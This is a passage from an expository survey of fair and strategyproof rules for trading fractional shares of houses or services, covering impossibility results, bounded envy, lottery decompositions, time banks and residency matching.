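| 4 | b, d, a, c | a, d, b, c | Agent 1 again gets no a and s of b, and agent 4 gets at least 1/3 of a. |
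| 5 | a, b, d, c | a, d, b, c | Agent 4 gets 3/4 of d, and agent 1 gets as much d as in list 4. |

In list 4, agents 2 and 3 must each get at least half a unit of a and b combined, and agent 4 gets at least a third, so s is at most 2/3. Agent 1 therefore gets at least a third of a unit of c and d combined. If it gets no c, all of this is d. If it gets some c, efficiency requires that agents 2 and 3 have no d, since they would trade any d for agent 1's c. Agents 1 and 4 then share d, and agent 4 can get at most 2/3 of it. Either way, agent 1 gets at least 1/3 of d.

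In list 5, everyone ranks a first and so keeps a quarter of it. Agent 4 must get a total of one unit of a, b and d, as in list 2, and efficiency rules out giving it any b, so it gets 3/4 of d. Agent 1's total of a and b is the same as in list 3, and its total of a, b and d is the same as in list 4, so it again gets at least 1/3 of d. Together the two agents would receive at least 13/12 of d, which is more than there is.

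With EENE in place of ETE, no strategyproof rule achieves even ex-post efficiency for three equal owners. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) proves that, with three agents, random priority is the only strategyproof and ex-post efficient rule that prevents strict envy between agents with the same ranking. Any rule that satisfies EENE prevents such envy, so only random priority could meet all three requirements. But random priority violates EENE in the three-agent economy above.

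### No justified envy and the weak form

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman also prove that when there are three or more agents, no mechanism can satisfy individual rationality, ordinal efficiency, no justified envy and weak strategyproofness together. In their example, three agents with strict rankings each own a whole house.

| Agent | Owns | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a, b, c |
| 2 | a | c, a, b |
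| 3 | b | a, c, b |

1. Agent 2 ranks b last and owns none of it, so individual rationality rules out b. If agent 2 kept some of a, it could trade it for c with agent 1 or agent 3, who both prefer a to c. Efficiency therefore gives agent 2 all of c.
2. Agents 1 and 3 share a and b. Each owns its worst house, so each would find the other's allotment acceptable, and any envy between them would be justified.
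3. Both prefer a to b, so no justified envy requires that each get half of a and half of b.
4. Now suppose agent 1 reports a, c, b. Its own house is no longer last in its reported ranking, so individual rationality rules out b for agents 1 and 2, and agent 3 must keep it. Efficiency then gives all of a to agent 1 and all of c to agent 2.
5. Agent 1 has raised its share of its favourite house from a half to one, which is better under all utilities.

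ETE and EENE impose no constraints in this conflict, because no two agents own the same things. Top trading cycles gives agent 1 all of a when agent 1 reports truthfully, so agent 1 has no reason to lie, but agent 3 then has justified envy. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman point out that the same problem arises with any fairness criterion that prevents agent 1 from getting all of a in the first economy.

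Yılmaz proved that with three or more agents, no mechanism can satisfy individual rationality, no justified envy and full strategyproofness, even if it need not be efficient. Katta and Sethuraman proved that if agents may be indifferent between objects, no mechanism for three or more agents can be ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategyproof. So even with equal splits, the weak strategyproofness of probabilistic serial depends on strict rankings.

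### The weak form without any fairness requirement

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman left open whether a rule could satisfy individual rationality, ordinal efficiency and weak strategyproofness if it did not have to be fair. Aziz (2015) proved in *Generalizing Top Trading Cycles for Housing Markets with Fractional Endowments* that no rule can. His proof uses five agents with strict rankings, each of whom owns half of each of two houses.

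| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of h1, 1/2 of h2 | h3, h1, h2, h4, h5 |
| 2 | 1/2 of h3, 1/2 of h5 | h5, h1, h2, h3, h4 |
| 3 | 1/2 of h1, 1/2 of h4 | h1, h4, h2, h3, h5 |
| 4 | 1/2 of h2, 1/2 of h4 | h2, h4, h1, h3, h5 |
| 5 | 1/2 of h3, 1/2 of h5 | h5, h3, h1, h2, h4 |

Under individual rationality, agents 3, 4 and 5 receive exactly what they own. Agents 2 and 5 both rank h5 first, so each keeps its half of h5, and agent 5 can fill the rest of its allotment only with h3. Only agents 3 and 4 can receive h4, and each can take only half of it.

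That leaves half of h1, half of h2 and half of h3 for agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 likes h3 best of these and agent 2 likes it least, so efficiency requires that agent 1 receive the half of h3. Both prefer h1 to h2. Let x be the amount of h1 that agent 2 receives, so that agent 1 receives 1/2 − x.

- If x is above 0, agent 1 can report h1, h3, h2, h4, h5. Individual rationality then guarantees it half of h1, and efficiency still gives it half of h3.
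- If x is below 1/2, agent 2 can report h5, h1, h3, h2, h4. Individual rationality then rules out h2 for agent 2, so agent 1 must take all of the available h2. Efficiency gives h3 to agent 1 and the whole half of h1 to agent 2.

Since x cannot be both 0 and 1/2, at least one agent always has a lie that benefits them whatever their utilities. Adding agents who each own their favourite house extends the result to larger economies.

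Yu and Zhang's balanced trading procedure is individually rational and ordinally efficient, so the theorem applies to it. Whatever parameters the designer chooses, agents 2 and 5 first keep their halves of h5. Agent 1 takes no h1 until h3 has run out, and by then it has exchanged its half of h1 for agent 2's half of h3. So x is always 1/2, and agent 1 is left with h2. If agent 1 instead reports h1 as its favourite, it keeps h1 and exchanges h2 for h3.

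The conflict depends on who owns what, since with equal splits probabilistic serial satisfies all three of Aziz's requirements and EENE as well.

### Whole houses and fractions

In Shapley and Scarf's housing market, top trading cycles is strategyproof, efficient and individually rational, and Ma proved in 1994 that no other deterministic rule is. Donthu and colleagues extend this result to rules that use lotteries. They show that top trading cycles is still the only such rule when strategyproofness is weakened to top-strategyproofness, which requires only that no lie increase an agent's chance of getting its favourite object. A designer who wants these properties therefore cannot use lotteries to make the outcome fairer.

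Donthu and colleagues defend their focus on whole houses by noting that each person now has a particular house, even if it was originally assigned by lottery. This is a good argument for reassigning tenants, but it doesn't apply to co-owners who divide a house by time, because they still own fractions of it.

Altuntaş and Phan (2022), in *Trading Probabilities Along Cycles*, study exchange when agents can own fractions of objects. In their rules, each object's owners have a fixed order, and only the first owner with some of the object left may trade it, so each object points to one agent at a time, as in top trading cycles. All these rules are ordinally efficient, but none is both individually rational and strategyproof if even one agent owns fractions of two or more objects.

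This theorem covers every endowment table with such an agent, while the proofs by Athanassoglou and Sethuraman and by Aziz each use a particular table. But it applies only to one family of rules, so a different rule might still work for some other table. Rules in this family can also violate ETE. In one example, two agents with the same endowment and the same ranking both want to trade c for b with a third agent, and whichever of the two is first in line makes the whole trade.

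### What a designer can keep

Leaving everyone with their endowments is strategyproof and individually rational. It also satisfies EENE, since equal owners keep identical allotments. Truthfulness and fairness between equal owners can therefore conflict only when the designer also wants gains from trade. Letting agents choose in a fixed order, regardless of what they own, is strategyproof and ordinally efficient but violates individual rationality and ETE.

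A lottery over top trading cycles gives up less. The designer draws one whole object for each agent, choosing each object with probability equal to the agent's share of it, and then runs top trading cycles from the drawn objects. No agent can gain by lying, whatever the draw, so none can gain on average. Each agent gets something at least as good as the object drawn for it, which makes the lottery individually rational. The lottery satisfies equal treatment of equals if the draw treats equal owners alike.

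In the four-owner economy, one coin flip can determine whether agent 1 or agent 2 starts with o1, and a second flip can determine whether agent 3 or agent 4 starts with o2. The other agent in each pair starts with o3 or o4.

| Starts with o1 | Starts with o2 | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Agent 4 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 3 | o2 | o3 | o1 | o4 |
| Agent 1 | Agent 4 | o2 | o4 | o3 | o1 |
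| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | o3 | o1 | o2 | o4 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 4 | o4 | o1 | o3 | o2 |

Each row has probability 1/4, and the averages equal the allocation that balanced trading produces. So in this economy the designer gets truthful reports without giving up ordinal efficiency or EENE.

Altuntaş and Phan note that such mixtures are usually not ordinally efficient. With equal splits and a uniformly random draw, the lottery is equivalent to random priority, which can also violate equal-endowment no envy.

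Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, settled a long-standing question by showing that random priority is not the only rule that satisfies strategyproofness, ETE and ex-post efficiency. They also showed that any strategyproof rule that improves on it must violate bounded invariance, which says roughly that how an agent ranks the objects below a given one does not affect how the rule divides that object. Under such a rule, changes at the bottom of one agent's list can alter how others share the objects at the top.

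Requiring truthfulness sacrifices more efficiency if agents may refuse objects. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) measure this loss as waste, which occurs when an agent and an object it would accept are each left over with positive probability. Suppose agent 1 accepts only a and c, agent 2 only b and c, and agents 3 and 4 only b and a, each preferring the first object listed. Under random priority, c is left over with probability 1/6, when agents 1 and 2 choose first. Agent 1 gets nothing in another sixth of the orders, although it would have accepted c. Basteck and Ehlers prove that every strategyproof and ex-post efficient rule satisfying ETE wastes at least this much for some set of rankings, and that random priority never wastes more when there are three objects or four agents.

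A designer who prefers to keep efficiency and EENE has to judge how likely agents are to lie. In large markets, each agent has little influence on the outcome, and Garg and colleagues note that Hylland and Zeckhauser's market with prices becomes approximately truthful. Aziz points out that, under his own trading procedure, deciding whether an agent has a lie that benefits it under all utilities is NP-hard, so no known method finds such lies quickly in every economy. Some lies are still easy to find, because in all the examples above the lying agent only swaps two neighbouring objects in its ranking, and an agent with a short list could try every such swap.

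## Fairness between owners of unequal shares

Because ETE and EENE compare only agents with identical endowments, a change of a thousandth in one endowment is enough to escape both.

In the four-owner economy, for example, suppose agent 2 starts with a thousandth more of o4 and a thousandth less of o3, agent 4 starts with the reverse, and the rankings stay the same. Agents 1 and 3 then exchange everything they own, and agents 2 and 4 keep what they have.

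| Agent | Endowment | Allotment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 of o1, 0.5 of o3 | 0.5 of o2, 0.5 of o4 |
| 2 | 0.5 of o1, 0.499 of o3, 0.001 of o4 | the same as its endowment |
| 3 | 0.5 of o2, 0.5 of o4 | 0.5 of o1, 0.5 of o3 |
| 4 | 0.5 of o2, 0.499 of o4, 0.001 of o3 | the same as its endowment |

EENE ruled out this exchange when agents 1 and 2 owned the same shares. Now all four endowments differ, so the allocation satisfies both criteria. Yet agent 2 is hardly better off than before. It receives 0.501 of a unit in total of its three best objects (o1, o2 and o4), while agent 1 receives a whole unit of them. If anything, agent 2's complaint is stronger, because its endowment now includes slightly more of o4, which both agents prefer to o3.

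*Fair Allocation of Improvements* (Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2026) describes a court case about a redevelopment in which homeowners exchanged old flats for new ones. One owner complained that she had gained 19 square metres while her neighbours had gained 23. The judges rejected her claims, reasoning that fairness requires only equal treatment of equals and that owners of different flats are not equals. By that standard, few owners in any building could object to how they fared compared with their neighbours.

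### Bounded envy

Yu and Zhang close the gap by letting the permitted envy grow with the difference in endowments. They compare the size of agent i's envy of agent j, which is the largest gap between their running totals by i's ranking, with j's advantage in endowment. To find that advantage, they take every object of which j owns more than i and add up the differences. Bounded envy requires that, for every pair of agents,

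the maximum over k of Tᵢ(pⱼ, k) − Tᵢ(pᵢ, k) ≤ the sum over all objects o of max{ωⱼ(o) − ωᵢ(o), 0}.

If the endowments are equal, the right-hand side is zero and i may not envy j at all, so bounded envy implies EENE. If they are almost equal, the right-hand side is almost zero, so a tiny difference in endowments no longer allows a large difference in treatment. In the altered economy, agent 1's only advantage over agent 2 is a thousandth of o3. Agent 2 may therefore envy agent 1 by at most 0.001, but its envy after the exchange is 0.499.

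Balanced trading, in which co-owners supply equal amounts, stays within the bound. In the original economy, agents 1 and 2 each got a quarter of o4. In the altered one, agent 1 gets 0.2495 of o4 and agent 2 gets 0.2505, so agent 1 envies agent 2 by 0.001, which equals agent 2's advantage.

An agent can have an advantage without owning more of everything. In an example from Yu and Zhang, agent i owns all of a and ranks the objects c, a, b, while agent j owns half of b and half of c and ranks them c, b, a. If both keep their endowments, i envies j by 1/2, because j has half of c and i has none. This envy is within the bound, because j's advantage is 1/2 for b plus 1/2 for c, which is 1.

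This example also shows that the bound can be loose, since the half unit of b counts towards j's advantage even though i likes b least. When every agent owns one unit in total, the two agents' advantages over each other are equal, because if j owns more of some objects, i must own equally more of others. The advantage then measures how much the two endowments differ, not which is better. If the agents own no object in common, the advantage is a whole unit and the bound excludes nothing.

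Thomson mentions a test by Yamashige (1997) that depends on who owns more. It requires that an agent who starts with at least as much of every good as another agent not envy that agent after trade. When each agent owns one unit in total, nobody can own more of every object than someone else, but a designer could compare endowments by stochastic dominance instead. In the altered economy, agent 2's endowment dominates agent 1's under both agents' rankings, so this version would also rule out the exchange between agents 1 and 3.

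### How balanced trading keeps envy within the bound

Yu and Zhang prove that balanced trading satisfies bounded envy if the amounts that co-owners supply meet a condition called bounded advantage. Whenever one agent has at least as much of an object left as another, it must

- supply at least as much of that object in the current step, and
- still have at least as much of it left afterwards.

The larger owner therefore never trades less than the smaller one, but its lead in the amount traded cannot exceed its lead in ownership.

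The proof starts like the one for EENE. Take the k at which i's envy of j is largest, and stop the procedure when the last of i's k best objects runs out. By then i has received as much of those objects as it has given up in total, and j has received no more of them than it has given up. So i's envy is at most the amount j has given up minus the amount i has given up, and this difference can be split by object:

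- If i started with at least as much of an object as j, then j has given up no more of it than i, so the object adds nothing to the envy.
- If j started with more, j still has at least as much left as i. The difference in what they have given up is therefore no larger than the difference in what they started with.

Adding these limits over all objects gives j's advantage.

### Equal or proportional amounts

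Balanced trading meets the condition whether co-owners supply an object in equal amounts or in proportion to what they have left. The two versions can give quite different results when people own unequal shares of an object that is hard to trade away.

| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Kate | 3/4 of b, 1/4 of d | c, b, d, e |
| Leo | 1/4 of b, 3/4 of d | c, b, d, e |
| Mia | 1/2 of c, 1/2 of e | b, c, e, d |
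| Ned | 1/2 of c, 1/2 of e | c, b, e, d |

Ned keeps his half of c, so only Mia is willing to exchange c for b. Kate and Leo together have a whole unit of b to offer her, but she has only half a unit of c. The next table shows the outcomes under the two versions and the outcome if Kate supplies all of the b that Mia receives.

| Who supplies b | Kate gets of c, b, d | Leo gets of c, b, d |
|---|---|---|
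| Both, in equal amounts | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4, 0, 3/4 |
| Both, in proportion to their shares | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8, 3/4 |
| Kate alone | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 |

All three arrangements satisfy bounded advantage, even the last, because Kate still has as much b as Leo when c runs out. All three also satisfy bounded envy. Individual rationality forces Kate's total of b and c to be 3/4 and Leo's to be 1/4, so Leo must envy Kate by at least 1/2. This minimum equals Kate's advantage, and Leo's envy does not exceed it in any of the three arrangements.

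The case for equal amounts is that the chance to get c comes from Mia's tastes, and neither Kate nor Leo did anything to create it. Kate already benefits from her larger share, since she has half of b left after the trade while Leo has none. Giving her more of c as well would give her a second advantage.

Proportional supply treats every share of b alike, because each owner exchanges half of what they have. This seems right if Kate and Leo bought their shares at the same price. Proportional supply also makes a family's total independent of how the family divides its property. Suppose Kate's three quarters of b belonged to three relatives with the same ranking, each owning a quarter. Under equal supply, the relatives would get 3/8 of c in total, while Kate alone would get 1/4. Under proportional supply, the total would be 3/8 either way.

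Yu and Zhang prove that proportional supply and equal supply both become approximately strategyproof in large markets as preferences become diverse, so truthfulness does not help to decide between them. A better basis for choosing is what a share represents. Proportional supply suits shares people have paid for, and equal supply suits shares they hold by luck or administrative decision.

### Comparing trades instead of allotments

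Another way to compare unequal owners is to look at what each gains through trade. David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed this in 1972 for ordinary divisible goods, and Thomson also credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with the idea. An agent's net trade is its allotment minus its endowment:

tᵢ = pᵢ − ωᵢ.

Trades are fair in this sense if no agent i would rather have ωᵢ + tⱼ than ωᵢ + tᵢ. The comparison counts only if i owns enough to make j's trade.

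In the earlier market for wine and flour, Cora owned less than Ann and Ben and envied their bundles, but she had no reason to envy their trades. She gave 8 kilos of flour for 4 bottles of wine, while Ann gave 2 kilos for 1 bottle. Ann's trade would have left Cora with 1 bottle and 14 kilos, which she likes less than her own 4 bottles and 8 kilos. She could not have made Ben's trade, because he gave up wine and she started with none.

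Market trades always satisfy this condition, since anyone who owns enough to make another person's trade can afford it at the same prices. Schmeidler and Vind also defined a stronger condition, under which agents may repeat and combine other agents' trades. For instance, if Cora had made Ann's trade four times, she would have ended up with the same bundle she got from her own trade. Thomson reports that market trades also satisfy the stronger condition and that, under weak assumptions about preferences, no other trades do.

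If i and j have the same endowment, then ωᵢ + tⱼ is j's allotment. Fair net trades therefore imply that equal owners do not envy each other.

With shares of objects, leaving out every trade that an agent cannot make would leave out a great deal. Altuntaş and Phan instead scale the other agent's trade down. If j gave up 0.4 of an object and i owns only 0.2 of it, half of j's trade is within i's means. Their scaling factor depends only on endowments:

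α(i, j) = the smaller of 1 and the lowest ratio ωᵢ(o)/ωⱼ(o) among the objects o that j owns.

They then require pᵢ ≽ᵢ ωᵢ + α(i, j)·tⱼ for every pair. When endowments are equal, α is 1 and the condition becomes EENE.

This requirement distinguishes between the three arrangements for Kate and Leo. Leo owns a third as much b as Kate, so α is 1/3 when he considers her trade. Under equal supply, his own trade gives him 1/4 of c, and a third of Kate's would give him only 1/12. Under proportional supply, his own trade and a third of Kate's both give him 1/8. If Kate supplies all of the b, Leo gets no c, but a third of her trade would give him 1/6, so he has a valid complaint.

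However, the scaling factor brings back a discontinuity. In the altered four-owner economy, agent 2 owns a thousandth of o4 and agent 1 owns none. α is therefore zero when agent 1 considers agent 2's trade, and the condition requires only that agent 1 do at least as well as with its endowment. A rule could let agent 2 trade nearly all of its o3 for o4 while letting agent 1 trade almost none, and agent 1 would have no valid complaint about agent 2. Bounded envy would rule this out.

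Altuntaş and Phan consider basing the scaling factor on what j gave up instead of what j owned. That would solve this problem, because agent 1 has enough o3 to make agent 2's trade. But the factor would then vary across allocations, and they point out that agents with similar endowments could get a weaker comparison than agents with very different ones. They leave open whether any rule can satisfy this stricter condition.

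To meet their own condition approximately, Altuntaş and Phan let the co-owners of each object take turns to trade small portions of it. The smaller the portions, the less one owner can get ahead of another, and the closer the outcome comes to satisfying the condition. They ask whether an individually rational and ordinally efficient rule could satisfy it exactly. Balanced trading does, with either equal or proportional supply. The proof again stops the procedure when the last of i's k best objects runs out:

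1. By then, i's trades have raised its total of those k objects by the amount it has given up of all other objects.
2. Trade has raised j's total of the k objects by no more than j has given up of the other objects.
3. Under equal supply, if i still has some of an object, it has given up at least as much of it as j. If i has run out, it has given up its whole share, which is at least α times j's share.
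4. Under proportional supply, i and j have given up the same fraction of their shares of each object, so i has again given up at least α times as much as j.

So i's gain at every k is at least α times j's gain, as the condition requires.

### Whether the endowments deserve respect

Both approaches take the endowments as given. Comparing net trades lets any initial inequality carry through to the final allotments. Bounded envy limits how far trade can widen the inequality but does not reduce it. Thomson notes that an endowment can be just a starting point that the final allocation is allowed to depend on, whether or not its owner is entitled to it.

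It is also not enough to check that two people don't envy each other's endowments, because trade can create envy between them. Suppose one person owns a flat by the park, a second owns a flat by the station, and each prefers their own flat to the other's. A third person owns a flat with a sea view, which both of them like best, and swaps it for the flat by the park. The second person now envies the first, who has the sea view. Thomson concludes from similar cases with divisible goods that a designer cannot choose fairness standards for endowments, trades and final allocations independently.

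His own way of linking them is a test of efficient final allocations. An allocation is acceptable if, however people swap their final bundles among themselves, a new round of trade can lead back to it. When people trade ordinary divisible goods in a competitive market, the only allocations that pass are those the market produces from an equal division. A designer who accepts this test therefore cannot defend unequal endowments merely by pointing out that everyone traded at the same prices.

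In many disputes, nobody knows yet who owns what. *Fair allocation of disputed properties* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2014) studies people whose claims to several goods add up to more than there is. For example, two heirs might claim 60 and 30 days a year in a house that is available for 60 days. An authority first assigns rights based only on the claims, giving nobody more than they claim, and people then trade voluntarily.

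| Rule for assigning rights | First heir | Second heir | Matching fairness test after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards, up to each claim | 30 days | 30 days | Nobody prefers another's bundle |
| Equal losses | 45 days | 15 days | Nobody prefers another's sacrifice |
| Proportional division | 40 days | 20 days | Nobody prefers another's rate of compensation |

A person's sacrifice is their claim minus what they finally receive, and their rate of compensation is the fraction of the claim that they receive. Ju and Moreno-Ternero prove that each test, together with mild conditions on how the assignment responds to changes in the problem, leads to the rule beside it. They apply the first two tests only where claims are similar enough to allow an equal division of awards or losses.

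In the first case, only an equal assignment prevents envy for all possible tastes. If the authority gives one heir more than the other, their tastes may leave no trade that would benefit both. Voluntary trade then changes nothing, and the heir with the smaller assignment can envy the other. With a competitive market in the second stage, the first two rules also lead to efficient outcomes, but no two-stage procedure satisfies both efficiency and the third test.

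The same three rules divided the opportunity to trade with Mia. Equal awards corresponds to equal supply, proportional division to proportional supply, and equal losses to Kate supplying everything. A designer who used one of these rules to settle who owns b would have some reason to use the same rule to decide who may trade it.

Klein Elmalem and her co-authors go further in respecting what people owned by comparing how much each owner gains. Each homeowner values all the old and new flats in money. A person's gain is the value of their new flat and any payment, minus the value of their old flat. An owner envies a neighbour if, by the owner's own valuations, the neighbour gained more. The homeowner in the court case could make this complaint even though no neighbour had owned an identical flat.

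But such envy may be impossible to remove, even with payments. Suppose two owners receive identical new flats. The first values her old flat at 10 more than her neighbour's, and the second values his at 20 more than hers. Each thinks the other has gained more. A payment from one to the other reduces one person's envy by as much as it increases the other's, so their combined envy is always 30. The best the designer can do is have the first owner pay the second 2.5, which leaves each with envy of 15.

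Klein Elmalem and colleagues show that if everyone agrees on the values of the old flats, suitable payments can make any assignment with the highest total value free of envy. An appraiser could supply common values, but owners may not accept them. Asking owners for their own valuations gives them a reason to exaggerate, because under the procedure that Klein Elmalem and colleagues propose, overstating the value of one's old flat raises the payment one receives without affecting who gets which new flat. They suggest asking instead what each owner would pay for features such as a high floor or a parking space. An owner who exaggerates the value of a feature of the old flat then risks paying too much for a new flat that has it.

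## Turning shares into actual assignments

In the four-owner economy, balanced trading gives agent 1 half of o2, a quarter of o3 and a quarter of o4. If these are houses that people can use in turn, agent 1 spends six months a year in o2 and three months each in o3 and o4. If the shares are probabilities, agent 1 gets one house permanently, with a one-half chance that it is o2. Someone therefore has to turn the table of shares into a timetable or lottery that never puts two people in the same house at once. Separate draws for each agent would not work, because agents 3 and 4 could both draw o1.

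### The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem

By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, a suitable timetable or lottery always exists. Take any table without negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to one. The theorem guarantees that this table is a weighted average of whole assignments, in which each agent has exactly one object. The weights add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities or as fractions of a year. The designer can find them as follows:

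1. Find a whole assignment that gives each agent an object of which it still has a positive share.
2. Give this assignment a weight no larger than the smallest share it uses.
3. Subtract the weight from each of those shares, and repeat until no shares are left.

The first step is always possible. Any k agents hold k units in total, and no object supplies more than one unit, so these agents must have shares in at least k different objects. By Hall's marriage theorem, every agent can therefore get a different object in which they have a share. After each subtraction, all rows and columns still have equal sums, so the same argument applies. If the designer always uses the largest possible weight, at least one share falls to zero each time, and the process ends within n² rounds.

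For the four-owner economy, four assignments with a weight of 1/4 each are enough.

| Draw | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Envy between equal owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o2 | o1 | o3 | o4 | None |
| 2 | o2 | o4 | o3 | o1 | 2 envies 1, 3 envies 4 |
| 3 | o3 | o1 | o2 | o4 | 1 envies 2, 4 envies 3 |
| 4 | o4 | o3 | o1 | o2 | 2 envies 1, 4 envies 3 |

Subtracting the first draw leaves each agent with a quarter of three different objects. The second draw leaves each with a quarter of two objects, and the third leaves each with a quarter of one. Those remaining objects form the fourth draw. Reading down the columns gives back the original shares. Agent 2, for example, gets o1 in two draws, and o4 and o3 in one draw each.

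Every assignment that can be drawn is Pareto efficient. If, after some draw, the agents could make a trade that helped someone and hurt nobody, adding that trade to the draw would improve the table, which is impossible because the table is ordinally efficient.

### Fairness over a year and fairness before a draw

Suppose the four agents use the draws as a timetable, with one draw for each quarter of the year. In the last quarter, agent 2 lives in o3, its worst house, while agent 1, who owned the same shares, lives in o4, which agent 2 prefers. But over the year all four agents receive exactly the shares that balanced trading gave them, so EENE and ETE hold for what they actually get.

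This assumes that three months in a house are worth the same at any time of year. If one house is by the sea, the owners can treat summer and winter stays there as separate objects. Yu and Zhang allow for this in exchanges of services, where a service's description can include its time and place.

If the agents instead hold a single lottery and the fourth draw comes up, agent 2 keeps o3 and agent 1 keeps o4. Agent 2 then permanently envies agent 1, who brought the same shares, so EENE fails after the draw even though both criteria held before it.

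No whole assignment would have been a good substitute. Only the first draw leaves no envy between equal owners, but choosing it for certain would violate individual rationality, because agents 3 and 4 would get neither of the two better houses although each owned half of o2. Taking turns is fairer than a draw, as with the two sisters who both want the house by the sea. If people cannot take turns, fairness before the draw may be the most a designer can offer, though that is little consolation when the stakes are high and the draw happens only once.

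Different lotteries can produce the same table, so the designer can still choose among them. In *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment*, Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues (2026) show why the choice matters, using three agents who all rank the objects a, b, c and have a third of each. Listing the objects of agents 1, 2 and 3 in order, one lottery picks (a, b, c), (b, c, a) or (c, a, b) with equal probability. Agent 2 then envies agent 1 in two cases out of three. If the lottery instead picks with equal probability among all six possible assignments, each agent envies each other agent half the time. With more agents, the first kind of lottery can make one agent envy another almost every time.

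Kawase and colleagues propose that no agent should envy any other with a probability above 1/2. When two agents have the same ranking, one of them envies the other after every draw, so a lower limit would be impossible. Random priority always meets the limit, because each agent chooses before any given rival in half of the orders. Probabilistic serial produces only a table of shares, so whether it meets the limit depends on how the designer draws an assignment from that table.

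For agents with the same ranking and, under ETE, identical allotments, a simple remedy is to shuffle their objects among them at random after the draw. This leaves the table unchanged, and each of these agents then envies each of the others exactly half the time.

The choice of lottery can achieve more when agents have different rankings. Three lotteries that produce the balanced-trading allocation in the four-owner economy compare as follows.

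| Lottery | 1 envies 2 | 2 envies 1 | 3 envies 4 | 4 envies 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles after two coin flips | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The four draws above | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Three outcomes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last lottery gives the first draw a probability of 1/2. With probability 1/4 each, agents 1 to 4 instead get (o3, o4, o1, o2) or (o4, o3, o2, o1). No lottery with the same table can leave equal owners without envy more often, because only the first draw does so and the shares limit its probability to 1/2.

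This improvement shifts envy to other pairs of agents. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Envy-Free Decompositions of Random Assignments* that after any draw, the number of agents whom an agent envies equals the number of objects it prefers to its own. Its average depends only on the agent's allotment, so a different lottery can only redistribute the envy. In the four-owner economy, each agent envies 5/4 others on average. Agent 2 envies agent 3 with probability 1/4 under the four draws and 1/2 under the three outcomes. Moving envy away from equal owners makes sense if their complaints against each other are the strongest.

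Li and colleagues prove by computer that with four agents, every envy-free table has a lottery within the limit of 1/2. Their theorem does not cover the table here, which contains envy between unequal owners, but all three lotteries still meet the limit. For arbitrary tables, deciding whether such a lottery exists is strongly NP-complete. Starting with the largest possible weights, as the three-outcome lottery does, is not always safe. Li and colleagues construct other cases in which that method makes one agent envy another with probability close to (n − 1)/n.

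### Time banks

Members of a time bank help one another with jobs such as gardening, lifts and computer training, and pay in hours. Timebanking UK's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) counts 104 time banks in operation, 61 in development and 25,723 people exchanging time.

A member's endowment is the number of hours of each service they can offer. Two members are equal owners if they offer the same hours of the same services. If two members each offer two hours of gardening, equal-endowment no envy (EENE) requires that neither envy the help the other receives, even if one wants tutoring and the other wants lifts.

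Existing time banks use a broader idea of equality. One hour of any service usually earns one credit, so a gardener and a lawyer who each give two hours can claim the same amount in return. However, a credit does not guarantee access to any particular service. *Organizing Time Banks* (Andersson, Cseh and colleagues, 2018) describes how members find each other through a broker or by browsing offers online. No central rule decides who trades with whom, and some members find credits easier to earn than to spend. If two gardeners with equal credits both want a tutor who has only one free hour, the first to ask may get it.

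Yu and Zhang propose balanced trading as a central rule. Members would list their hours and rank the services, and could reserve some of their time and limit how much of each service they receive. Applying EENE would then require comparing the hours members offer for exchange, since two people with the same skills may reserve different amounts. Everyone gives up as much time as they receive, so the proposal fits the principle of an hour for an hour. A market with prices fits it less well because, as Echenique and colleagues note, it would reward members whose services are in greater demand with better assignments.

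Andersson and colleagues propose a different rule, under which members say only which services they would accept and how many hours of each. The rule arranges as many hours of exchange as possible, then settles any remaining choices in favour of members with higher priority. Members cannot gain by misreporting. *Corrigendum to Organizing Time Exchanges* corrects a faulty proof, but this result still holds.

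In one of their examples, members 1 and 2 have one hour each, and members 3 and 4 have two hours each. Members 1 and 2 will accept help from either member 3 or member 4, and vice versa. If member 3 has priority over member 4, member 3 trades both hours and member 4 trades none. Drawing the priority order at random gives them an equal chance, but one of them still gets nothing. If they each traded one hour instead, the total amount of exchange would be the same. Hours are small units, so a time bank can often treat people equally without a lottery. If someone's share in a table is an hour and a half of tutoring a month, the bank can arrange one hour in one month and two in the next.

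In autumn 2018, a version of the priority rule was used to arrange visits for 21 doctoral students from 10 economics departments in Denmark, Norway and Sweden who wanted to practise their job talks elsewhere. All of them got a place, and each department hosted as many visitors as it sent.

### Medical residency places

A health authority may want a minimum number of doctors in rural regions and a maximum in cities. Yu and Zhang propose a way to meet both kinds of limit, based on a model of the Japanese residency match that Yuichiro Kamada and Fuhito Kojima published in 2015.

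1. The authority chooses how many doctors each hospital will get. The numbers must respect the regional limits, and it must be impossible to give one hospital more doctors without giving another fewer.
2. Every doctor receives an equal share of the places at each hospital.
3. The doctors exchange these shares through balanced trading, supplying equal amounts.

A doctor's endowment is thus partly a right to work in popular hospitals and partly an obligation to work in unpopular ones. All the doctors are equal owners, so EENE rules out envy among them.

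Suppose four doctors are to fill two places in a city, one in a town and one in a rural area.

| Doctor | Ranking | Starts with city, town, rural | Ends with city, town, rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | city, town, rural | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| D | rural, city, town | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1 |

Doctor D takes over the rural obligations of the other three in return for D's shares of the city and town places. If D had the same ranking as the others, nobody could trade, and each doctor would face a one-in-four chance of the rural post.

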